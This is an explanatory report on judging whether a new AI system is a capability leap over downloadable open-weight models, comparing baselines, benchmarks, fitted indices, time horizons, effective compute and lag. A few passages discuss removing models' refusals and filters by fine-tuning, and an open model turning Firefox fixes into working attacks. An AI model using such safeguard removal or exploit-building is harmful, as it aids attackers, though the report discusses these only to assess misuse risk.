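# How large a capability gain over open-weight models counts as a leap

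## What are open-weight models, and why compare a new system with them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. They start as random values, and the developer adjusts them repeatedly while feeding the model text, code and images. By the end of training, the weights contain everything the model has learned. The program that does the arithmetic with them is short by comparison and usually public, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Outsiders who are allowed to use the model send requests to the developer's servers through an app or a paid interface.

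People often measure how much a new AI system adds by comparing it with the best open-weight models, which they treat as a baseline for what anyone can already do.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run one, because the files can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 4 November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. A single machine with a consumer graphics card has almost no chance of running the model, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Companies and researchers with strong hardware can run it without depending on a provider and keep control of their data, according to News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

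They can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. This adjusts the weights for a new purpose and takes far less work than building a model from scratch. According to a report in *Models & labs*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, the software company Cognition made its coding model SWE-2.1 by fine-tuning a Moonshot open-weight model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions: a firm that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name.

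Open-weight is a looser term than open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks AI developers for an account of the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included such an account. Some models are fully open. A Swiss public consortium, for example, published its model's weights, data and training code together. Outsiders can inspect how such a model was made and try to rebuild it, which the weights alone do not allow. The distinction matters little for judging a leap, since a model's abilities come with its weights.

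### How testers measure capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for grading them. Terminal-Bench-Science, for instance, has 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. A task counts as solved only if the result passes every check. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 63%, in tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026).

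A capability index combines several benchmarks into one number. The same company's Intelligence Index combines nine, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of the total, so a model that gains ten points on that benchmark and none on the others gains about 1.5 points on the index. The weights reflect a judgement about which work matters, and other testers judge differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) left out fields such as government and real estate and built 206 tasks in areas where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, biology and trading.

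A model takes a test through a harness, the software that hands over the task, supplies tools such as web search or a programming environment, and decides when an attempt is over. The harness can change the result a great deal. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a set of very hard academic questions. According to Moonshot's own figures, reprinted by IT之家, its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 51.1% on the exam without tools, and Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.8%. With tools, Kimi scores 70.0% and Claude 67.7%, so the open-weight model moves from almost nine points behind to about two points ahead.

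Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. If a comparison runs one model at maximum effort and the other at its default, the difference in settings will therefore create a gap in their scores.

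### The leading pair in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led the closed models on 3 December 2026, on the scale that Artificial Analysis keeps for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, about three months behind by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Newer releases had not displaced Kimi or Fable 5.2. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka placed it below Kimi. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came out nine days after Fable 5.2 and entered the Intelligence Index in third place, behind Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Fable's lead over Astra is thin, though. The blogger thezvi observed in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable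 leads only at maximum effort and the two tie one setting lower. Kan and colleagues ranked Astra first on their own benchmark, so it would also be reasonable to choose Astra as the closed model in the pair.

### Why open-weight models make a good baseline

The plainest reason to compare a new system with open-weight models is that anyone can have them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants the weights of the earlier Kimi K3 free of charge "to any person". Nobody checks who downloads them, though the hardware is too expensive for most individuals; a company or a government can afford it. Anthropic, by contrast, decides what its customers get. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Any paying subscriber can use Fable, but it comes with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. To use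 Mythos, an organisation has to apply and pass a check.

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Closed models, by contrast, can be withdrawn. OpenAI plans to end API access to GPT-5 and o3, including versions that customers have fine-tuned, on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Withdrawal can also come at short notice. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, recalls that government directives took earlier Fable and Mythos models off the market. If Moonshot deleted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face, copies that people had already downloaded would still work.

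This means an open-weight baseline can rise but does not fall. A baseline of closed models could fall if, for example, a government suspended the best of them. The next system to appear would then look like a bigger leap than it would have before the suspension, even though the system itself was no different.

The remaining reason is that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Developers add filters that screen requests and answers, and they train the model to refuse certain requests. A person who runs the weights on their own machines can leave out the filters and fine-tune the refusals away. It therefore makes sense to measure what an open-weight model can do after somebody has tried to remove its safeguards, since its behaviour on the day of release is a poor guide to that.

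Moonshot tried to get around this by removing cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the released model solves 81% of the problems in one of the company's internal hacking tests, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version, as Metro Libre reports. Removing the data is harder to reverse than a filter, because a user has to supply the missing training. But people who wanted more hacking skill could get it from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, which scores 85.7% on the same test in Moonshot's own table.

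Open-weight models therefore set a minimum for what people can do with AI, including people whom no developer would accept as customers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an example. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security hole, the fix can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A new closed system that can do the same adds little to the danger. People who ask about a leap usually want to know the new system's marginal uplift, which is what it lets people do beyond what open-weight models already allow.

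Comparing a new system with open-weight models understates what most AI users can already do, because they have closed models as well. A system could be far ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and still offer a Fable subscriber almost nothing new. The open-weight baseline is the right one for questions of misuse and control, because those concern capabilities that nobody can withhold or withdraw. It works less well for judging whether a new product will change people's work.

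### Who asks, and what hangs on it

Governments have to decide when a new system warrants intervention. Mozilla recounts that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026), the argument continued in the American technology industry when Amazon released Ergo, with supporters of open weights citing access and competition and critics citing safety. If a closed system can do barely more than Kimi, restricting it burdens its users and protects hardly anybody. If it can do much more, a restriction may work only until open-weight models catch up.

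Developers face a similar decision before each release. Outside evaluators, including the AI Security Institute and METR, tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their public release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Developers use results like these to choose safeguards and decide who gets access without them. A company that plans to publish weights has more at stake because it cannot correct a misjudgement afterwards.

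Forecasters mainly treat the gap as a length of time. Epoch AI tracks how far open models lag behind and how quickly the strongest capabilities become widely accessible. A capability available only on one company's servers today will probably reach everyone later, and the size of the gap helps forecasters estimate when. If they misjudge it, they could tell defenders they have a year to prepare when they have only a few months.

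Buyers want to know whether the better model is worth its price. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic charges four times as much for Fable 5.2. Capability is only one factor in the decision. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared 19 kinds of business department and found that those where a new model had improved more on a benchmark tended to shift more of their use to the strongest models. The correlation was 0.34, so benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in that shift. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 17% named weak model performance as a challenge, and 27% named the cost of infrastructure.

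All four groups hear claims that they cannot check. IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an Amazon conference on 1 December 2026 that the next generation of models may be the smartest thing people have ever encountered. He did not say which existing model he was comparing it with, what scale he was using, or how far ahead it would be. Even a numerical gap depends on which tests and models are included. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between open-weight models and the leader went from 3 points to 12 because the tests had changed, and it was 26 points if only models whose weights were already out were counted. A usable threshold for a leap therefore needs a baseline, a unit and a size.

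## Which open-weight models, and on what date, should be the baseline?

Suppose a company promises in December 2026 that its next system will be a leap beyond the models anyone can download. To check the promise a year later, a reader has to know whether the company meant the models available in December 2026 or those available when the new system arrives. The promise also doesn't specify whether a model counts before its weights are released, whether one model can represent all of them, how hard testers should try to get the best performance from it, or whether the new system must be available to the public. Each of these choices can change whether the new system counts as a leap.

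### Today's open models or next year's

A frozen baseline is the set of open-weight models available on a stated date, usually the date of the claim. A moving baseline is the set available when the new system arrives.

A closed model's lead depends on whether it is compared with today's best open-weight model or with the best one available when it is released. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the best closed models have been gaining about 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed them by an average of 8 points between January and late May 2026. If both groups keep gaining 14 points a year, the best closed model a year from now will score 22 points above today's best open model, but only 8 points above the best open model of that time, the same lead as today. The 22-point difference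 would not be a leap, because it consists of the existing gap plus a year of ordinary progress.

If the baseline is frozen, closed models will eventually cross any threshold. At the same pace, the best closed model would be 15 points above today's open models after six months and 50 points above after three years. A forecast that a future system will be far beyond today's open models therefore gives almost no information unless it includes a date.

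Frozen baselines are still useful for some purposes. A security team that has tested its defences against Kimi K3.1 Pro may want to know how much more next year's best system could do. The 22-point gap measures that, but it doesn't show whether the new system is unusual.

Epoch's measurement uses a moving baseline. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

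A moving baseline needs an exact date, because the gap changes from week to week in ways that a five-month average hides. In Epoch's table, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 was 9.5 points below GPT-5.4 Pro when OpenAI released that model on 5 March. Kimi K2.6 narrowed the gap to 6.1 points on 20 April, and GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to almost 8 points three days later. The lag in days grows even when nobody releases anything. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on the day its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

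It also has a weakness, because the verdict depends on what open-model developers do. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how tighter American rules on renting out AI chips have reportedly delayed releases by the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months. If open-weight releases stopped altogether, the gap would grow from 8 points to 15 in half a year, and a closed system that was exactly on trend could pass for a leap. Calling it a leap would be reasonable if the question is how much it adds to what people can do with downloadable models, but the larger gap would not be evidence that closed developers had sped up.

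Whoever sets the baseline should record the model's name as well as its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and 46 a few days later, after Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring models of every period with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is a product of its era. Because an open-weight model's weights stay available, testers can run an old one again on new tests, which they can't do with a closed model once its company has withdrawn it.

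### Announced or downloadable

Developers often let customers use a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro into its apps and paid interface on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release. For twelve days, then, two baselines were in use, and only one included Kimi.

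The choice of baseline mattered a great deal in those twelve days. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis gave Google's closed model Gemini 4 Argon 50 points on its revised index, 4 more than Kimi and 18 more than the best models whose weights were already out. Because the index had been revised, someone who read that week that open models were 12 points behind could not have known whether the figure came from the old version without Kimi or the new version with it.

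Artificial Analysis marked Kimi as a model without released weights, but other sources were less careful. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called the earlier Kimi K3 open-source on 18 July, but Moonshot didn't release its weights until 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) was more careful in October, saying that the new model would almost certainly take first place once Moonshot had published it.

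For questions about misuse, a model should count from the day its weights can be downloaded, because until then the developer can still screen requests and shut people out. Raschka counts from that day. Counting from the announcement would have cut Kimi's lag at release from 64 days to 52. Announced models have some claim to be counted, since Moonshot kept its word both times, and a forecaster who ignored Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1 November would have been out of date three days later. But a promised release can be delayed, and the weights may belong to a different version from the one that impressed testers, as with Kimi and its missing cybersecurity data.

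### One model or the best in each field

Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models overall in December 2026, but not on every test. Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest among open models, with 28%, on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test in which graders judge whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, Kimi scored 67%, higher than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested, open or closed.

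Choosing a single baseline model is even harder for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published on 16 October, named GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model on Epoch's index for that field. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later. In Moonshot's own results, which IT之家 reprinted, Kimi beats GLM-5.3 by 74.7% to 54.4% on one hacking test and by 20.7% to 15.0% on another, while DeepSeek's model beats both on a third. GLM-5.3 may therefore no longer have been the right baseline for hacking by early November.

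People can download several models and use each for what it does best, so the best open model in each field is closer to what is available than any single model. This baseline is at least as high as a single model's, which makes it harder for a new system to qualify as a leap. It can be slightly too high, because when the top score on each benchmark is picked from many models, some of those scores will be partly due to luck.

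Judging by field also means there is no single verdict. In October no closed model was ahead of Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi 37%. The baseline should therefore match the claim. If a company claims a leap in hacking, its model should be compared with the best open models at hacking, while a claim about general ability can be tested against the best single open model overall.

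### As shipped or at its best

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting its best performance. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 29.8% of the problems in ZeroBench, a test of visual reasoning, in an average attempt. With the same weights, it solves 39% if it gets five attempts and one correct answer is enough, and 63% if it can also write and run Python code.

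GPT-6 Astra solves 43.2% in an average attempt, which puts it well ahead of Kimi without extra help but well behind Kimi with five attempts and Python. Astra reaches 58% when it also gets five attempts and Python. Evaluators should test both models under the same conditions to find out which is more capable. But to measure what a new system adds for a determined attacker, they should give the open model all the help that the attacker realistically could, and compare it with the new system in the form people will get.

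Fine-tuning can achieve more than tools. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further and making some changes to its design. kv.by reports that the model's score rose from 44 to 55 on the old Intelligence Index and from 13% to 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On Moonshot's hacking test, it rose from 33.3% to 81%, even without the cybersecurity data. Kimi K3's weights had been public since July, so in principle anyone could have started from them and got much of the way to K3.1 Pro before Moonshot did.

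In practice hardly anyone could, because Moonshot used far more computation for this stage of training than it had for K3, covered hundreds of kinds of task and rebuilt much of its software to do it. An elicited baseline, meaning the open model after a serious attempt to improve it, is well defined only if it specifies a budget, such as $1 million and three months for a competent team. Without a budget, the baseline could be as high as whatever the best laboratory in the world could make from the weights. In 2025, before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI built roughly this kind of baseline by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

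The comparison should also state the closed model's effort setting. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index, 11 points below Kimi at its maximum setting. The difference between the top settings is smaller. thezvi notes that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 at its maximum setting and 62 one step below.

### A released system or an internal one

All these comparisons use closed models that outsiders have been able to test. Developers also have unreleased models, which they are still checking, consider too dangerous or too expensive to offer, or prefer to keep from competitors. Epoch gives a model an ECI score only if the model has enough public benchmark results. For example, its table lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without a score.

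The public gap is the difference in score between the best open-weight model and the best released closed model. The true gap is at least as large, because it also includes internal models, which may score higher. The true lag is likewise at least as long as the public one. Raschka's 93 days run from the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and he adds that laboratories may have reached such scores earlier in private.

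It is hard to say how much the public gap leaves out. If the best internal model were two months ahead of the best released one, then at 14 points a year it would add a little over 2 points to Epoch's gap of 8. A six-month lead would add 7 points and nearly double the gap. The conversion from months to points may not hold, though. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, on how much more insiders at AI companies know than the public, points out that two months could contain much more progress if AI begins to speed up research.

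The argument assumes that O is accurate. If testers have not elicited the open model's full ability, the measured gap is too large, and that error may outweigh the effect of leaving out internal models. (Epoch thinks open models' scores are more likely to be too high, because these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.) The argument also applies only to models that people can download. Moonshot has unreleased models too, including the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with its hacking skill intact, so the public gap is not a lower bound on how far Moonshot is behind Anthropic.

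Unreleased models can also make gradual progress look like a leap. If a company trains two models in succession and releases only the second, the public sees two steps of progress at once. For a threshold that outsiders can check, the released�system is still the better choice, or an internal one if independent evaluators have tested it. A government worried about what a company might do with its unreleased models needs to compare those models with the open-weight baseline, and has to get their scores from the company.

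### A definition that settles all five choices

These choices might give the following definition. A closed model counts as a leap if the public can use it and it scores at least 20 points higher on version 5 of the Intelligence Index than the best single open-weight model that anyone can download on the day of the comparison. Both models run at maximum effort in Artificial Analysis's own harness, without further fine-tuning. The 20-point threshold is only an example.

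In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware. That 18-point gap was too small to count as a leap under the definition. A month earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 did count as one, with 58 points against 32 for the best downloadable models. Fable 5.2 scored higher than Opus 5.5 but didn't qualify because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in between.

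Changing a single choice reverses either verdict:

| Closed system and date | Choice changed | Open baseline | Gap | Leap at 20 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, late November | none | 47 | 18 | no |
| Fable 5.2, late November | baseline frozen on 27 October | 32 | 33 | yes |
| Opus 5.5, 27 October | none | 32 | 26 | yes |
| Opus 5.5, 27 October | announced models count | 46 | 12 | no |
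| Opus 5.5, 27 October | Opus runs at low effort | 32 | 3 | no |

An elicited baseline could also reverse the October verdict. With a budget as large as Moonshot's, the baseline would include what Moonshot made from Kimi K3's public weights, and the gap would return to 12 points. If internal models counted, an unreleased Anthropic model only 2 points better than Fable 5.2 would have been a leap in November, and nobody outside the company could have checked.

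## In what units can a capability gap be measured?

People state capability gaps between models in five units: raw benchmark scores, points on a fitted index, the length of task a model can complete, training computation, and calendar time. Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 18 points on the Intelligence Index in late November 2026, and Raschka put Kimi about three months behind the closed models. Converting points into months requires knowing how many points the closed models gain in a month, which depends on how the index combines its tests.

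### Raw benchmark scores

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model solves. Percentages are easy to read, but a gain of ten percentage points means more near the top of the scale than in the middle. A model that improves from 50% to 60% fails on 40 tasks in a hundred instead of 50, so it has eliminated a fifth of its failures. A model that improves from 85% to 95% has eliminated two thirds of them.

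Odds show the difference more clearly. The odds are the number of successes per failure, so a score of 50% means odds of 1, and a score of 95% means odds of 19. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, because multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds.

| Change in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by | Gain in log-odds |
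|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 85% to 95% | 5.7 | 19 | 3.4 | 1.21 |
| 89% to 99% | 8.1 | 99 | 12.2 | 2.50 |
| 37% to 68% | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.29 |

The last row shows the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on the HLE-Diamond exam. In log-odds, this gap of 31 percentage points is about as large as the 10-point gap between 85% and 95%.

An index that averages percentages doesn't account for this. A gain of ten percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science adds 1.5 points to the Intelligence Index whether the model started at 50% or 85%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, one of the index's nine components, a test of office work called AA-Briefcase, uses an Elo rating instead of a percentage. The company calculates this rating, a kind also used in chess, by comparing models' results in pairs.

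Log-odds also have problems. If 3% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, and differences above that level are meaningless but look enormous in log-odds. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses scores about 25%, so a score near that level is not evidence of ability. No transformation can recover the gap between two models that both solve everything or both solve nothing. To compare models that are far apart, testers need several benchmarks of different difficulty and a way to put the scores on one scale.

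### Points on a fitted index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out such a scale, and Epoch AI uses it for the ECI. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners use item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two: its difficulty, and a slope that determines how fast scores rise as models improve. The three numbers predict a score:

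expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Equivalently, the log-odds of success equal the slope times the difference between capability and difficulty.

Scores from models tested on two benchmarks let us convert results from one benchmark to the other. Suppose a model scores 80% on an old test and 40% on a new one, and both tests have the same slope. Its odds of a correct answer are 4 on the old test and 2/3 on the new one, so the odds are six times as high on the old test. Another model has taken only the new test and scores 60%, which means odds of 1.5. Its odds on the old test should be 9, which is a score of 90%, and we can compare that with the first model's 80%.

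Real results never fit this neatly, so a computer finds the numbers that fit them best overall. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It did not use the models' release dates or how much computation went into them.

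Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which finds a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best one. According to Epoch's *Methodology*, a model's published ECI is the average of its range. To receive a score, a model needs at least four benchmark results that are neither near zero nor near perfect.

The results alone cannot fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the differences between them, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes would also leave the predicted scores unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit, and someone has to choose the values of two points on it. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

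Each point multiplies a model's odds of success by e^slope, where the slope depends on the benchmark. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). One point raises the odds by about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. If an open-weight model scores 50% on both, a closed model eight points ahead should score about 65% on WeirdML and 84% on ARC-AGI.

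Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. That follows from the S-shaped curve Epoch assumed. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

A single number for capability is also a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required understanding images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A closed model could be eight ECI points ahead of an open one and have no lead in a field where the open one is unusually good.

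A gap in points is hard to interpret without knowing how fast models gain them. Epoch found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this reasoning ability improved by 6 points a year. In an analysis of the whole frontier, Epoch put growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The difference between 14 and 15 hardly matters, but at 8 points a year the same gap would represent much more time.

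### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis has the same problem as Epoch because it keeps replacing tests that have become too easy. When it did so in October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro lost nine points on the Intelligence Index. The company therefore uses a separate scale, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes this scale as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations, and uses each model's best-scoring effort setting.

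If the Progress Index works like the ECI, it uses models that have taken both old and new tests to link the two, and attributes a drop like Kimi's to harder tests rather than a weaker model. But its one-sentence description doesn't give the formula, the anchors or the slopes, or explain which results count. An outsider can use the index to see which of two models is ahead, but cannot work out how a ten-point lead changes the odds of success or check how much a revision has moved the scores.

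### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. This is easier to picture than points on an index, which do not show what a model can do. The length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, which may differ from the time the model takes.

METR has people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each one takes. A model then attempts the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

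Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. At eight hours it succeeds a third of the time. At two hours its odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, and at one hour they are 4 to 1, or 80%. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is one hour. If the odds fell to a quarter with each doubling, the 80% horizon would be two hours. Two models can thus tie at 50% while one is much more reliable on shorter tasks. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result, while the 50% horizon matters more to someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a success.

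Time horizons should be compared as ratios, because differences in hours give odd results. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, it is an ordinary step. Epoch takes the logarithm for this reason when it looks for changes in the trend. More broadly, the essay argues that nobody knows which scale is right. Progress across much the same models looks explosive when plotted in hours and steady when plotted in ECI points.

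The two scales rank models similarly. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with a known time horizon to fit a line from their own capability scores to the logarithm of the horizon. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

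The method stops working when a model can do almost everything in the test. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which success falls to 50%, including many that the model fails. If few tasks are long enough, one or two lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by hours, or the curve may cross 50% at a length for which there are no tasks. METR warned in the May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because somebody has to find out how long a skilled person takes to do work that lasts for days.

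When a closed model's time horizon is known only to be at least 16 hours, only a minimum gap can be calculated. If an open-weight model had a horizon of eight hours, the closed model would be ahead by a factor of at least two, but METR's tasks couldn't show whether the factor was two or ten.

### Effective compute

Developers can make a model more capable by using more computation to train it or by using that computation more efficiently. Effective compute expresses the gains from both in one unit. It measures how much more computation the developer of a weaker model would have needed, without changing its training methods, to match the stronger one.

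Ho and colleagues start from the observation that capability grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training computation:

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k is the gain from extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the different-sized models within each generation in the same way, so differences in capability within a generation came from computation alone. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for other models. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that each year developers needed about a sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability.

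The ratio of effective compute between two models is e^(capability difference / k), where the difference is in the paper's own capability units and k is a constant. The paper scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Those models are 20 ECI points apart, so one ECI point is about 0.042 of the paper's units. A gap of eight ECI points is then a factor of about 7 in effective compute. A fourfold increase in effective compute, which Anthropic has used as a trigger for new safety tests, is about five and a half ECI points.

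A gap measured in raw training computation can be very different from the same gap measured in effective compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as much computation as Moonshot used for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 scores only 1.8 ECI points higher, which is a factor of about 1.6 in effective compute. On these figures, Moonshot used its computation roughly seven times as efficiently. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, but the usual rate of improvement over that time explains a factor of only about 2.3. Some of the rest could come from distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because such models also benefit from the computation used to train the stronger model. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's training computation and Epoch marks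 its own figure as speculative.

Effective compute is the least certain of the five units. The three Llama generations gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, and nobody knows why the newest gave the lowest. With those values, an eight-point gap could be a factor of 5 to 16. The estimate of yearly improvement in methods is even less certain, ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50. The formula also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. A threshold in effective compute makes sense for a company comparing its own successive models, because it knows how it trained them. Outsiders comparing a closed model with an open one are better off measuring capability directly.

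### Calendar time

A lag is the easiest unit to understand and the one that forecasters and officials usually want. To turn a gap into a lag, divide it by the speed at which the closed frontier has been moving:

lag = gap / yearly growth

Converting a gap in points into a lag in time requires the closed models' rate of progress, because the lag is the time since the closed models were at the open models' current level. The same gap is a longer lag when progress is slower. A gap of 8 ECI points is nearly seven months at 14 points a year, but it would have been a full year at the earlier pace of 8 points a year.

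Another formula turns the lag into a ratio of time horizons:

horizon ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If time horizons double every four months, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks half as long. Ho and colleagues' conversion implies a doubling time of about four months, and they cite evidence from the original time-horizon study that the doubling time fell from seven months to four during 2024. With a seven-month doubling time, the leader could complete tasks only about 1.5 times as long as those of a model four months behind.

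With these formulas, an eight-point ECI gap can be written in every unit:

| Unit | Eight ECI points | What the conversion assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 50% against 65% | a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 |
| Raw score | 50% against 84% | a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 |
| Time horizon | 3 times as long | 5 points per doubling |
| Effective compute | 7 times as much | k = 0.168 |
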